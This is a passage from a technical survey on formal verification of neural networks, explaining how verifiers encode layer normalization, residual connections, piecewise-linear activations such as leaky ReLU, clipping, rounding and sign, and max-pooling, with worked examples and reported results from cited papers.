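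The paper compares three kinds of small transformer that classify restaurant and business reviews as positive or negative. The certified radius in the table is how far one word's numerical representation can move, in Euclidean distance, before the verifier can no longer prove that the answer stays the same. The attack distance is the distance to the nearest real word that changes the answer. The figures are averages for one-layer models on ten reviews.

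| Normalization | Accuracy | Certified radius | Attack distance | Radius as a share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.4 | 0.1% |
| Without the division | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.0 | 48% |
| None | 91.4% | 0.447 | 0.9 | 49% |

The certified radius is 25 times larger without the division, with almost no loss in accuracy. But the attack distance is also 15 times smaller, so the changed network may well be easier to fool by this measure. The last column, which is the better measure of the verifier itself, improves greatly. The ten reviews are a small sample, though the pattern also holds for two-layer models and on a second dataset.

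Later work still uses this workaround. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tightens the bounds on attention, the transformer layer that combines information from different positions. Its standard models, which have up to six layers, leave the variance out of normalization.

The division can also be removed after training. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed every layer normalization from all the models in GPT-2, an older series of language models from OpenAI. For the largest, GPT-2 XL, the prediction loss rose by only 0.03.

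Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, folded away a transformer's normalization layers specifically for verification. The model was the size of GPT-2 small and already had piecewise-linear substitutes for two of its other functions. Over 5,000 steps of further training, Somani replaced the standard deviation in each of the 25 normalization layers with a constant, then folded the resulting affine maps into the layers that followed. The loss rose by 0.0087.

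Somani also tested BandNorm, a piecewise-linear replacement that controls the positive and negative parts of the centered input separately. A model trained with BandNorm did worse than the model without normalization. Its loss was 0.184 above an ordinary baseline, compared with 0.072 for the model without normalization, and most of that 0.072 came from the other substitutions.

BandNorm also made proofs less reliable. On a retrained toy model, the checker returned "unknown" for 64 of 128 inputs on each of two tasks, even for perturbations as small as 0.001. A comparable model without normalization passed at every tested perturbation size up to 0.01. The perturbation could push the unresolved inputs from one linear piece of BandNorm to another, and the checker followed only one piece. A verifier that splits on the pieces could in principle settle these cases, but its search would be larger.

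Removing the division from a normalization layer keeps a verifier complete if the rest of the network is piecewise-linear, but its proofs then apply only to the changed network, not the original. Attention is a second obstacle in transformers because it multiplies variables by each other. Somani's largest exact proof therefore covers a small circuit for closing quotation marks, on 1,280 fixed prompts, with its attention replaced by a simple program.

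### Bounding the output

To verify the original network, a tool can bound the normalization. Bounding the numerator and the standard deviation separately can make the output bounds very loose. Suppose three centered inputs each lie in [−0.3, 0.3]. Each square could be 0, so interval arithmetic allows a variance of 0. With ε = 0.00001, the default in PyTorch, the smallest possible divisor is about 0.0032, and the upper bound on the output is about 95.

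With three inputs, the true output before the learned scale and shift is at most about 1.41 in magnitude, not 95. In general, the d outputs of a layer normalization at this stage sum to zero, and their squares sum to at most d. If one output is z, the others sum to −z, so their squares sum to at least z²/(d − 1). Therefore z² + z²/(d − 1) ≤ d, which simplifies to |z| ≤ √(d − 1).

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this limit instead of the more common √d. It holds for any positive ε, because ε can only shrink the outputs. The improvement is slight for wide layers. For example, with 768 features, the limit falls from 27.71 to 27.69. The limit is the same for every input region, so it can't be used to show that a small change to the input causes only a small change to the output.

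A method that uses only bounds is incomplete, meaning it cannot prove every true property. Liu and colleagues' method has this limitation for attention, even though refining the bounds lets it prove more properties.

### Splitting curved functions

A verifier can also split a curved function's input range into shorter ranges and bound the function more tightly on each one. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, which does this and is now part of α,β-CROWN. GenBaB handles division, squares and square roots, among other operations.

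Unlike a ReLU, a curved function has no obvious place to split, and its parts are still curved. GenBaB therefore precomputes a table of splitting points, choosing those that leave the least area between the upper and lower linear bounds. During the search, it estimates which split would most improve the final bound.

Layer normalization needs the square function, y = x², to compute its variance. Splitting the input range makes a straight-line approximation of this curve more accurate, but never exact. On [−1, 1], the line joining the ends of the curve is up to 1 too high. After a split at zero, the line for each half is at most ¼ too high, and each further halving of the range divides this maximum error by four.

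Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on four small vision transformers, excluding images that were easy to verify or already broken by an attack. GenBaB verified 242 of the 300 remaining cases, while the same verifier without splitting verified 22. Splitting only the ReLUs verified 235, so most of the gain came from them. The models use squares and square roots, which attention doesn't need, so the models probably contain a normalization that divides by a standard deviation. The experiments do not measure its effect separately.

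This approach is not strictly complete. If a property holds with a margin, enough splits should eventually prove it, provided that the bound errors shrink as the ranges do. If the worst case lies exactly on the boundary, the search may never end.

### Leaving linear arithmetic

The last option is to let the query contain products of variables. The normalization then has an exact description:

y·s = x − μ, s² = σ² + ε, s > 0,

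where μ, σ² and s are now variables tied to the current input. In the RMS example, which has no mean to subtract, the constraints are y·s = x and s² = (x² + 1)/2. At x = 7 they force s = 5 and y = 1.4.

*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) extends MILP with such quadratic constraints to encode attention exactly, after replacing its softmax with a piecewise-linear function. Although this extended format could also express layer normalization, the paper removes the division because dividing by a small variance makes the bounds on the variables too loose. Even with an exact encoding, the solver needs good bounds to finish in reasonable time.

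In principle, this route preserves completeness, because algorithms exist that decide any set of polynomial constraints over the real numbers. Their running time, however, can grow extremely fast with the number of variables. Practical quadratic solvers usually split the ranges of continuous variables and stop at a numerical tolerance, so they share some of GenBaB's limits. Neither these algorithms nor quadratic solvers can handle a softmax, because its exponentials are not polynomials.

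Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, in the floating-point arithmetic it uses. The program has finitely many possible inputs, so an exact answer always exists in principle. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents a benchmark for tools of this kind and discusses layer normalization among the basic layers. It limits those layers to between 2 and 10 dimensions because software verifiers struggle with even simple linear algebra beyond very small sizes.

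## How do residual connections enter the query?

A residual connection, also called a skip or shortcut connection, adds the input of a group of layers to the group's output. It adds a few terms to the query's linear equations, provided that both paths use the same variables for their shared input.

He, Zhang and colleagues introduced residual connections in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) because very deep networks trained badly without them. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their plain 34-layer network had a higher error than the plain 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). With residual connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%.

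### One equation per output

A residual block computes y = x + F(x), where F is a short stack of layers. In He and colleagues' networks, F has two or three convolutions with ReLUs between them. Batch normalization directly follows each convolution, so a verifier can fold it backward. If F has two affine layers, the block becomes

s = W₁x + b₁, r = max(s, 0), y = W₂r + b₂ + x.

The last part is one linear equation per output. The variables x enter it directly and also through r. For example, a block with two inputs and one ReLU might add these constraints:

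- s = x₁ − 2x₂ + 1
- r = max(s, 0)
- y₁ = 3r + x₁
- y₂ = −r + x₂

At x = (1, 0.5), the equations give s = 1, r = 1 and y = (4, −0.5). Without the shortcut, the last two equations would be y₁ = 3r and y₂ = −r. The shortcut therefore adds two terms but no variable or disjunction, and the only choice is still the phase of r. He et al. apply another ReLU after the addition, and it has two phases like any other.

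The addition requires x and F(x) to have the same size. When a block increases the number of channels, He and colleagues either pad the shortcut with channels of zeros or multiply it by a matrix, which gives y = F(x) + Wₛx. In their image networks, this projection is a 1×1 convolution, with stride 2 if F halves the resolution. Both kinds of shortcut are linear. In the example, a projection might change the first output to y₁ = 3r + 2x₁ + x₂, while an output in a zero-padded channel has no shortcut term.

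### Concatenation

Some networks place the outputs of several layers side by side instead of adding them. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016) argues that this gives later layers more varied inputs. In the journal version, *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020), the input to layer ℓ is the list [x₀, x₁, …, x_(ℓ−1)] of all earlier outputs in the same block.

Concatenation needs no arithmetic, so a verifier can collect the existing variables into a longer list. If the next neuron has weights (2, −1, 4) on three concatenated values, its equation is y = 2x₀ − x₁ + 4x₂ plus a constant. The equations get longer with depth. A block of 12 such layers has 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 links between layers, compared with 12 in a plain chain. If each layer normalizes the list with its own constants before a ReLU, the same variable can feed a different ReLU every time a layer uses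 it.

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, cover both designs with one formula, in which each layer's value is a sum of functions of all earlier layers:

zᵢ = fᵢ₁(z₁) + fᵢ₂(z₂) + … + fᵢ,ᵢ₋₁(zᵢ₋₁).

In a plain chain, only the last term is present. A shortcut adds an earlier one.

### Why the two paths must share their variables

For x in [−1, 1], the residual block y = x − ReLU(x) has the exact range [−1, 0]. If x is positive, the two terms cancel and y = 0. If x is negative, the ReLU outputs 0 and y = x.

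Suppose a translator gives each path its own copy of the input, x′ for the shortcut and x″ for the ReLU, but omits the constraint x′ = x″. The query then allows x′ = 1 with x″ = 0, so y = 1, and x′ = −1 with x″ = 1, so y = −2. The range of y grows to [−2, 1]. A verifier checking y ≤ 0.5 would report a counterexample that the network cannot produce.

A correct query can't produce this error, but interval arithmetic does when it computes bounds. It puts x in [−1, 1] and ReLU(x) in [0, 1], then subtracts the intervals as if x and ReLU(x) were unrelated, which again gives [−2, 1].

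The addition itself adds no case splits, but these loose bounds can cause extra ones in an exact verifier. If a second block of the same form follows the first, the true input range of its ReLU is [−1, 0], so that ReLU is stably inactive. Interval arithmetic gives the range as [−2, 1], which leaves the ReLU unstable. The error grows with each block, and after n blocks the interval is [−(n + 1), 1], although the true range is still [−1, 0].

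Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020) warn in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* that in very deep networks, such as the 18-layer ResNet, imprecision can grow exponentially until the numbers overflow.

### Bounds that keep the link

Symbolic bound propagation, the backward substitution that DeepPoly performs, avoids much of this loss because it substitutes numeric bounds only at the end. In the example, y = x − r, where r = max(x, 0), so x starts with coefficient 1 and r with −1.

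The next step replaces r. An upper bound on y needs a lower bound on r, and r ≥ αx is valid for any α from 0 to 1. This substitution contributes −α to the coefficient of x. Adding the contributions from the two paths gives

y ≤ (1 − α)x.

On [−1, 1], the right-hand side is at most 1 − α. This bound is 0, which is exact, when α = 1, and 1, no better than the interval bound, when α = 0. Song and colleagues use the same slope for the ReLU's upper and lower lines, here ½, and would get a bound of ½. The upper edge of the ReLU's triangle, r ≤ (x + 1)/2, gives the lower bound y ≥ (x − 1)/2, which is at least −1. The relaxation thus keeps the link between the paths, but how much this tightens the upper bound depends on α. Verifiers that tune α by gradient descent would move it toward 1 here.

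The traversal would use the wrong coefficient if it continued backward from x after only one path had arrived. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) therefore presents an algorithm that counts, for each node, how many of the nodes that use it are still unprocessed. The traversal goes past a node only when this count reaches zero, so that all the contributions have been summed. Researchers had previously derived such bounds by hand for each architecture. This algorithm, in the auto_LiRPA library, handles any graph whose individual operations it can bound.

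LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, use the same kind of count in their C++ tool, Luna. They also point out that constants can be counted twice. Suppose the network's output is z = y + 3, with a true range of [2, 3]. The backward pass reaches the block's addition with the constant 3. If it sent that constant down both paths, the total would include 6 instead of 3, and the bounds would be [5, 6]. These bounds exclude every actual output, so the verifier could accept false properties as proven. Luna avoids this by sending the constant down only one path, while Xu and colleagues keep a single running total for the whole graph.

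Other methods also preserve the link. Mirman and colleagues use zonotopes, which represent each value as a center plus multiples of shared error terms, so errors common to both paths can partly cancel. Tjeng and colleagues compute bounds with linear programs that include the constraint r ≥ x. In the example, these programs give the exact range [−1, 0] without requiring a choice of α.

### Recovering the graph from the constraints

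These bound computations need the network's graph, but a query only lists variables and constraints. The variables that constraints share are enough to rebuild the graph. If x appears in the input of a ReLU and again in a later sum, the graph must branch at x.

According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou 2.0 automatically tries to infer the network's layers from the linear and non-linear constraints, and runs its network-level bound computations only if it succeeds. It also merges variables it finds to be equal, so a translator can write the shortcut as a separate copy with the equation x′ = x without doing harm.

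Wu and colleagues illustrate the feature with Decima, a graph neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. Decima is awkward to store in the usual model format because it is a graph neural network, so users wrote its constraints by hand. Marabou recovered a feed-forward structure with residual connections from these constraints, then checked whether someone submitting a job could get it scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved that this was impossible for the vast majority of the job profiles examined, but found that it was possible for some.

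### Turning the graph into a chain

Some verifiers accept only a chain of alternating affine and ReLU layers. For these verifiers, the network must carry x through the layers that compute F(x). Affine layers can copy x with an identity matrix, but a ReLU would replace its negative values with 0. Two methods preserve x exactly.

If l is a valid lower bound on x, the chain can compute

x = ReLU(x − l) + l.

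The input to this ReLU is never negative, so the unit is always active. For the example, l = −1, and the chain is

r₁ = ReLU(x), r₂ = ReLU(x + 1), y = r₂ − 1 − r₁.

At x = −0.5 this gives 0.5 − 1 − 0 = −0.5, which equals x. At x = −3, outside the input region, it gives −1 instead of −3, so the converted network matches the original only where the bound holds.

The second way needs no bound:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

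This identity holds for every x, but it uses two ReLUs, and both are unstable whenever x can have either sign. Their phases are opposite, so an exact search need not treat them as independent choices. But the triangle relaxation loses accuracy. At x = 0 with bounds of ±1, it allows each ReLU to output anything from 0 to ½, so the carried value can be anywhere in [−½, ½] instead of exactly 0.

| How x reaches the addition | Extra ReLUs per value, at each ReLU layer | Extra unstable units | Where it is exact |
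|---|---|---|---|
| Shared variable in a graph | 0 | 0 | everywhere |
| ReLU(x − l) + l | 1 | 0 | where x ≥ l |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 2 | up to 2 | everywhere |

The zero in the second row assumes that the verifier can prove x ≥ l itself. Suppose a careful method proves that the first block's output is at least −1, and the converter uses l = −1 to carry that output through the second block. A verifier that uses only interval arithmetic bounds the output to [−2, 1], so it computes a range of [−1, 2] for the extra ReLU's input and treats the unit as unstable. Using the looser bound l = −2 avoids this, and the conversion is still exact over the real numbers.

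Converting to a chain does not tighten the bounds from interval arithmetic either. In the example, r₁ is in [0, 1] and r₂ is in [0, 2], so the bounds on r₂ − 1 − r₁ are again [−2, 1].

*RMNet* (Meng, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) uses a special case of the shift to make networks run faster. In a standard residual network, x is the output of a ReLU and so is never negative, which means l = 0 works. The method adds one filter per input channel to the first convolution, each with a single weight of 1, and a matching set of inputs to the second. For a block with 64 channels and two 3×3 convolutions, the kernels grow from 73,728 weights to 147,456, but only 128 of the new weights are non-zero. In MobileNetV2, a compact image network, x can be negative, so *RMNet* replaces the ReLU on the extra channels with a function that has slope 1 on both sides of zero. A tool limited to ReLUs could not accept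 this function.

With 64 channels at a resolution of 56×56, as in an early stage of He and colleagues' networks, each block needs 200,704 extra units to carry values past its inner ReLU layer, doubling that layer's size. These units are all stable, so they enlarge the query without adding cases. Densely connected blocks need even more, because every earlier output has to pass through each ReLU layer until its last use.

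*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) presents a converter that uses the shift. It rewrites additions and concatenations as sums of affine layers, then works backward from the output until only a chain of layers remains. It also removes stably inactive ReLUs and merges stably active ones. PRIMA, an incomplete verifier, could run on a residual digit classifier with 71,650 ReLUs only after conversion, and it then verified only 1 of 31 properties.

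α,β-CROWN already accepts graphs, but its mean time on a residual image classifier with 286,820 ReLUs still fell from 14.3 to 5.7 seconds. Most of that gain probably comes from removing and merging stable units, which left about 7,200 ReLUs on average. Zhong and colleagues did not time the conversion to a chain separately, and they note that their method turns convolutions into fully connected layers, which can be slower to compute.

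### An early exact result on a large residual network

In the 2019 version of their paper, Tjeng and colleagues showed that exact verification was feasible for a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs. The network sorts small color images from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. It has nine convolutional layers in four blocks, followed by two fully connected layers. Each pixel value could change by up to 8/255 of its full range, and the mixed-integer solver had 1,200 seconds per image. The solver reached that limit on 0.31% of the test images and took 15 seconds on average.

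The training explains much of this success. Wong and colleagues had used a linear relaxation of the network to compute an upper bound on the worst loss that any allowed perturbation could cause, and had trained the network to minimize that bound. On average, only about 1,906 of its ReLUs (1.8%) were possibly unstable for a given image. For at least half of the images, the solver finished without branching.

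Tjeng and colleagues' comparison of two handwritten-digit networks supports this explanation. Both networks had the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs. The one trained with Wong and Kolter's earlier version of this bound had about 121 unstable ReLUs and took 3.5 seconds per image to verify. The other, trained on adversarial images found by an attack, had about 546 and took 136 seconds.

The residual network traded accuracy for stability and misclassified 72.9% of the unmodified test images. These images are already counterexamples, so only the remaining 27.1% could need a proof of robustness, and the solver timed out on about 1.1% of those. Overall, between 77.3% and 77.6% of the test images were misclassified or could be modified to cause a misclassification.

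## How are leaky ReLU, absolute value and similar functions encoded?

A query represents a piecewise-linear function of one variable as a disjunction with one case for each linear piece. Leaky ReLU and absolute value have two pieces, like ReLU. Clipping has three, and rounding has one for every integer it can output. A translator can often encode the same function in several ways, some of which need more case splits than others.

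### Leaky ReLU

A ReLU outputs 0 for every negative input, so a unit whose inputs are all negative stops learning. Leaky ReLU avoids this by multiplying negative inputs by a small slope α, such as 0.1. Its exact translation is

(x ≥ 0 and y = x) or (x ≤ 0 and y = αx).

For α between 0 and 1, this is the same as y = max(x, αx). Given bounds l < 0 < u, *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) writes the function in big-M form with one 0/1 variable, here called a:

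y ≥ x, y ≥ αx, y ≤ x − (1 − α)l(1 − a), y ≤ αx + (1 − α)ua.

Setting a = 1 forces y = x and x ≥ 0, while a = 0 forces y = αx and x ≤ 0.

A verifier that supports only ReLUs can use an identity instead:

y = αx + (1 − α)ReLU(x).

With α = 0.1, this gives 0.3 + 2.7 = 3 at x = 3 and −0.2 + 0 = −0.2 at x = −2. The rewriting adds one linear equation and still has two phases. It doesn't loosen the relaxation, because substituting the identity into the ReLU's big-M constraints gives exactly the four inequalities above. On [−4, 4], the relaxed leaky ReLU can output up to 1.8 at x = 0, compared with 2 for the ReLU.

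### Slopes above 1 or below 0

Some networks learn α during training, so it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The disjunction and the identity are correct for every α, but the other formulas may not be.

If α is greater than 1, the function is min(x, αx) instead of max(x, αx). For α = 2 and x = −1, the correct output is −2, but the maximum would give −1. The translator must reverse all four big-M inequalities. Otherwise, with α = 2 and bounds of ±4, a = 1 requires both y ≥ 2x and y ≤ 2x − 4, and a = 0 requires both y ≥ x and y ≤ x − 4. Neither case is possible, so the query has no solution and the verifier reports every property as proved.

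If α is negative, the big-M inequalities still work, but the function falls before it rises. For α = −0.5 and x in [−4, 4], the function outputs 2 and 4 at the ends, but its minimum is 0. A bound computation that checks only the ends would wrongly exclude outputs below 2.

At α = 1 the function is just y = x and needs no split. At α = −1 it is the absolute value.

### Absolute value with one ReLU or two

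The exact translation of y = |x| is

(x ≥ 0 and y = x) or (x ≤ 0 and y = −x).

There are two common ways to write it with ReLUs:

- y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
- y = 2ReLU(x) − x

The version of absolute value with two ReLUs has four nominal combinations of phases, but only two matter because ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) have opposite phases. A verifier that updates its bounds after each split does little extra work, since x ≥ 0 makes ReLU(−x) stably inactive. In a MILP, the translator can remove the redundant combinations by adding the equation a₁ + a₂ = 1 for the two binary variables. Without bound updates or this equation, ten absolute values have 2²⁰ (about a million) nominal combinations, compared with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for the version with one ReLU.

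Writing |x| as 2ReLU(x) − x needs only one ReLU but gives looser interval bounds than ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x in [−4, 4], the true range of |x| is [0, 4]. Interval arithmetic gives [−4, 12] for the version with one ReLU and [0, 8] for the version with two. The triangle relaxation gives the convex hull of the graph of |x| for both.

Equivalent formulas can thus need different numbers of splits, and the one with the fewest splits may not have the tightest bounds. A verifier with a built-in absolute value avoids this trade-off because it can split the function into only two phases and compute its exact range.

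### Why any one of these functions makes verification hard

Each function in the table can be written with one ReLU and an affine map, and the ReLU can be written with one copy of any of these functions.

| Function | Written with a ReLU | ReLU(x) written with it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, α ≠ 1 | αx + (1 − α)ReLU(x) | (leaky(x) − αx)/(1 − α) |
| Absolute value | 2ReLU(x) − x | (x + abs(x))/2 |
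| Maximum of two values | x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | max(x, 0) |

A translator can therefore express any of these functions in terms of any other by first writing it with ReLUs. For example, max(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂ + |x₁ − x₂|)/2.

Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Every ReLU can be rewritten as (x + |x|)/2 with only a slight increase in query size, so a fast method for queries with absolute values would also solve ReLU queries quickly. The same argument applies to the other functions in the table, so verification is NP-hard if the query allows affine maps and any one of these functions.

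*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the problem remains in NP for every piecewise-linear activation function. Given the right phases, a single linear program can confirm that a counterexample exists. Many curved functions are harder. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) reports that for many common non-linear activations, the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

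### Clipping, ReLU6 and hard tanh

Clipping confines a value to a range [c, d] and has three phases:

- x ≤ c and y = c
- c ≤ x ≤ d and y = x
- x ≥ d and y = d

ReLU6 clips to [0, 6] and hard tanh to [−1, 1]. Hard sigmoid is 0 up to some point, rises linearly to 1, and stays there. Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, point out that libraries use different versions of hard sigmoid, so the translator has to check where the slope begins and ends.

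Bounds can remove some phases without making the unit stable. If x is in [−0.5, 3], a hard tanh can't be in its lowest phase, so the verifier has two cases instead of three.

Clipping can also be written with two ReLUs:

y = c + ReLU(x − c) − ReLU(x − d).

Clipping x to the range [c, d], where c < d, can be written as c + ReLU(x − c) − ReLU(x − d). For ReLU6 at x = 8, this gives 0 + 8 − 2 = 6. Of the four combinations of active and inactive states for the two ReLUs, one is impossible because it needs both x ≤ c and x ≥ d. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) uses ReLUs to simulate clipping when it computes bounds.

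Unlike the rewritings of absolute value, this one loosens the relaxation. The convex hull of hard tanh on [−3, 3] is a quadrilateral with corners at (−3, −1), (−1, −1), (3, 1) and (1, 1), which allows outputs from −½ to ½ at x = 0. Relaxing each ReLU with a separate triangle allows outputs from −1 to 1 there.

Antal and colleagues compute the convex hull of any function with n linear pieces by taking the hull of the endpoints of every piece that lies within the bounds. This hull needs at most 2n inequalities.

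### Rounding

Rounding to the nearest integer has one phase for each integer k in range:

k − ½ ≤ x ≤ k + ½ and y = k.

If x is in [−3.2, 4.1], y can be any integer from −3 to 4, so there are eight phases. Quantized networks, which store values as small integers to save memory and time, use rounding and clipping throughout. An 8-bit value can have up to 256 phases.

A MILP can encode rounding to the nearest integer by declaring y to be an integer and requiring x − ½ ≤ y ≤ x + ½, without a separate binary variable for every integer. At x = 2.5, these constraints allow both 2 and 3, but the network always returns the same one.

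*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* adds a small constant ε to one side to settle rounding ties. For example, the constraints might be x − ½ + ε ≤ y ≤ x + ½, which round x = 2.5 to y = 3. But some inputs then have no solution. With ε = 0.01 and x = 2.495, y would have to be a whole number between 2.005 and 2.995. The query excludes this input, so it could miss a counterexample there. In a quantized network, x comes from integer arithmetic and can take only certain values, so a small enough ε excludes none of them.

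A verifier has to account for the rounding. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) reports that methods for standard networks are unsound for quantized ones. It also proves that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the property is stated in terms of the bits that store the numbers. PSPACE contains NP and is widely believed to be larger.

### Sign and step functions

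The sign function outputs +1 if x ≥ 0 and −1 if x < 0. A step function is the same except that its threshold and its two output values can be different. Both functions jump, so no combination of ReLUs and affine maps can express them exactly, because such combinations are always continuous. The exact translation of the sign function is

(x ≥ 0 and y = 1) or (x < 0 and y = −1).

The strict inequality is a problem because linear solvers normally accept only ≤, ≥ and =.

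One remedy is to replace x < 0 with x ≤ 0, which allows both outputs at x = 0. Proofs remain valid, but the verifier may report false counterexamples. Many network inputs can lead to this point. Suppose r = ReLU(x) and y = sign(r), with x in [−1, 1]. Since r is never negative, y is always 1. But the altered query also allows y = −1 for every x in [−1, 0], half of the input region. Running the real network on such a candidate exposes the error, but further splitting can't remove it because every phase is already fixed.

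Another option is to use x ≤ −ε. This removes the false counterexamples at 0 but also leaves out inputs between −ε and 0. The constraint is safe if x can never take those values, as in a binarized network whose sums are integers.

A third option, which is exact, is to make ε a variable in each case that needs x < 0 and maximize it subject to x ≤ −ε and the other constraints. The case has a solution with x < 0 exactly when the maximum is positive. In the example, r ≥ 0 means ε can't be positive, so the case y = −1 is impossible and the property holds.

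### Mixed-integer forms for any number of pieces

Suppose that a function has k pieces, and that piece i is y = mᵢx + dᵢ for x between hᵢ₋₁ and hᵢ. A standard MILP encoding gives each piece a 0/1 variable zᵢ and its own copy xᵢ of the input:

- z₁ + … + z_k = 1
- hᵢ₋₁zᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ hᵢzᵢ for every i
- x = x₁ + … + x_k
- y = (m₁x₁ + d₁z₁) + … + (m_kx_k + d_kz_k)

If z₂ = 1, all the other copies are 0, so x = x₂ and y = m₂x + d₂. The relaxation of this encoding is the convex hull of the function, but the encoding needs k extra continuous variables.

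Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022), in *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, study how to encode such functions when they have jumps. A MILP formulation can represent only closed sets, which include their own boundary, so they add the missing endpoint at each jump, which allows two outputs there. They note that this affects only a set of measure zero, but the example with r = ReLU(x) shows that this is true of the neuron's input, not the network's.

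Their formulation keeps one 0/1 variable per piece but drops the copies of x. Its relaxation is the tightest possible for a whole neuron together with its inputs. For a ReLU neuron, however, the number of inequalities can double with each additional non-zero weight. The solver therefore starts with a few inequalities and adds others only when its current solution violates them.

Anh-Nguyen and Huchette found a fast way to search for a violated inequality when the function is a staircase, meaning that every piece has either slope 0 or a shared slope s, as in ReLU, sign and rounding. For a neuron with n inputs and a function with k pieces, the search takes on the order of n log n + max(k, n) steps. A continuous function with several slopes is a sum of staircases, one for each slope. For example, leaky ReLU with α = 0.1 is 0.1·min(x, 0) + max(x, 0). If the function also jumps, the sum includes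 one more piecewise-constant function.

The method was tested on quantized digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Its relaxation alone, used as a quick, incomplete check, verified more images than big-M when there were many pieces. The table shows the results for 150 images at the largest perturbation tested.

| Pieces in the activation function | DeepPoly | Big-M | Anh-Nguyen and Huchette |
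|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 28 | 29 |
| 8 | 0 | 27 | 29 |
| 16 | 0 | 25 | 34 |
| 32 | 1 | 33 | 44 |

With 32 pieces, the new method took 1.41 seconds per image, compared with 1.14 for big-M.

The evidence for exact verification is weaker. Each method ran on ten images in six settings, with a time limit of two or three minutes. Both methods finished in time only in the setting with four pieces and the smaller perturbation. There the new method needed fewer search nodes (about 2,980 on average, compared with 3,930) but was slightly slower overall because it spent time finding inequalities. Both methods timed out in the other five settings, although the new one came somewhat closer to an answer.

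### Built-in functions and general disjunctions in Marabou

Marabou originally supported only ReLU and max. Wu and colleagues report that version 2.0 also has built-in constraints for leaky ReLU, absolute value, sign, rounding and clipping. The sign constraint builds on *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020). In Marabou's Python interface, a user adds each function by naming its input and output variables. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) demonstrates this for ReLU and sign.

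For other functions, Marabou accepts a general disjunction, in which the user lists the cases and the linear constraints in each. For example, a function that moves every input toward zero by 1, and outputs 0 for inputs already within 1 of zero, has these cases:

- x ≤ −1 and y = x + 1
- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y = 0
- x ≥ 1 and y = x − 1

Marabou 2.0 also rewrites its constraints so that a case split changes only bounds. For y = max(x₁, x₂), it introduces the variables a₁ = y − x₁ and a₂ = y − x₂, both at least 0. A split then sets a₁ ≤ 0 in one case and a₂ ≤ 0 in the other. The same method works for the absolute value, which is max(x, −x). Adding equations during the search would require the linear solver to rebuild its working table, and Wu and colleagues found that avoiding this cut the solver's running time by more than half.

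When Marabou returns UNSAT, it can produce a certificate that a separate program can check. This works for all its piecewise-linear constraints except rounding and clipping. A user who needs a certificate could probably get one by rewriting clipping with ReLUs or as a disjunction, since both are supported.

### Splitting sets of values

Antal and colleagues use a different exact method, which computes every output the network can produce. It represents the possible values at a layer as a star set, which consists of a center plus a combination of fixed directions, with linear constraints on the coefficients. An affine layer changes the center and directions. At an unstable unit, the method splits the set into one part for each phase and applies the phase's formula to that part. Leaky ReLU and unit step produce up to two parts, and hard tanh and hard sigmoid up to three.

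The ACAS Xu networks were run twice, once with code written for ReLUs and once with code for any piecewise-linear function, to see how much the more general code hurts performance. On all 90 queries, both versions produced the same number of sets and the same answers. Running times were comparable, although the ReLU code was notably faster on some queries.

They also checked a small thermostat controller with 20 ReLUs and a unit step that turns the heater on or off. One property required the heater to turn off between 22 and 23 °C. The exact method found a violation in 32 milliseconds using four sets, while the relaxed method was inconclusive after 21 milliseconds. A second property required the heater to turn on below 17 °C, with no lower limit on the temperature. Both methods proved it, the exact one in 77 milliseconds and the relaxed one in 111.

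The third network classifies sonar echoes as rock or metal, using 60 ReLUs followed by a hard sigmoid and a unit step. For four echoes and four perturbation sizes, the exact method proved robustness in 14 of the 16 cases and refuted it in the other two, while the relaxed method proved it in 13 and left three undecided. The relaxed method's longest run took 0.4 seconds, but the exact method needed 206 seconds for one case.

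These experiments don't show how the method performs with many hard sigmoids or steps, because each network has at most one of each, at the output. The hard sigmoid in the sonar network may be unnecessary. If the step's threshold is strictly between 0 and 1, a single threshold on the hard sigmoid's input gives the same classification with two phases.

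## How is max-pooling written as a choice between inputs?

Max-pooling replaces each window of values with its largest value, separately in each channel. A common choice is a 2×2 window with a stride of 2, so the windows don't overlap and each output depends on four inputs. The convolution in the earlier 3×3 example produced a grid with rows (−3, 4) and (2, −2). Pooling this grid with one 2×2 window gives 4.

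For a window with inputs x₁ to x_k, the layer computes y = max(x₁, …, x_k). Wherever xᵢ is the largest input, the output is simply xᵢ, so the function has k linear pieces. Its exact translation is a disjunction with k phases, and phase i is

y = xᵢ and xᵢ ≥ xⱼ for every other input j.

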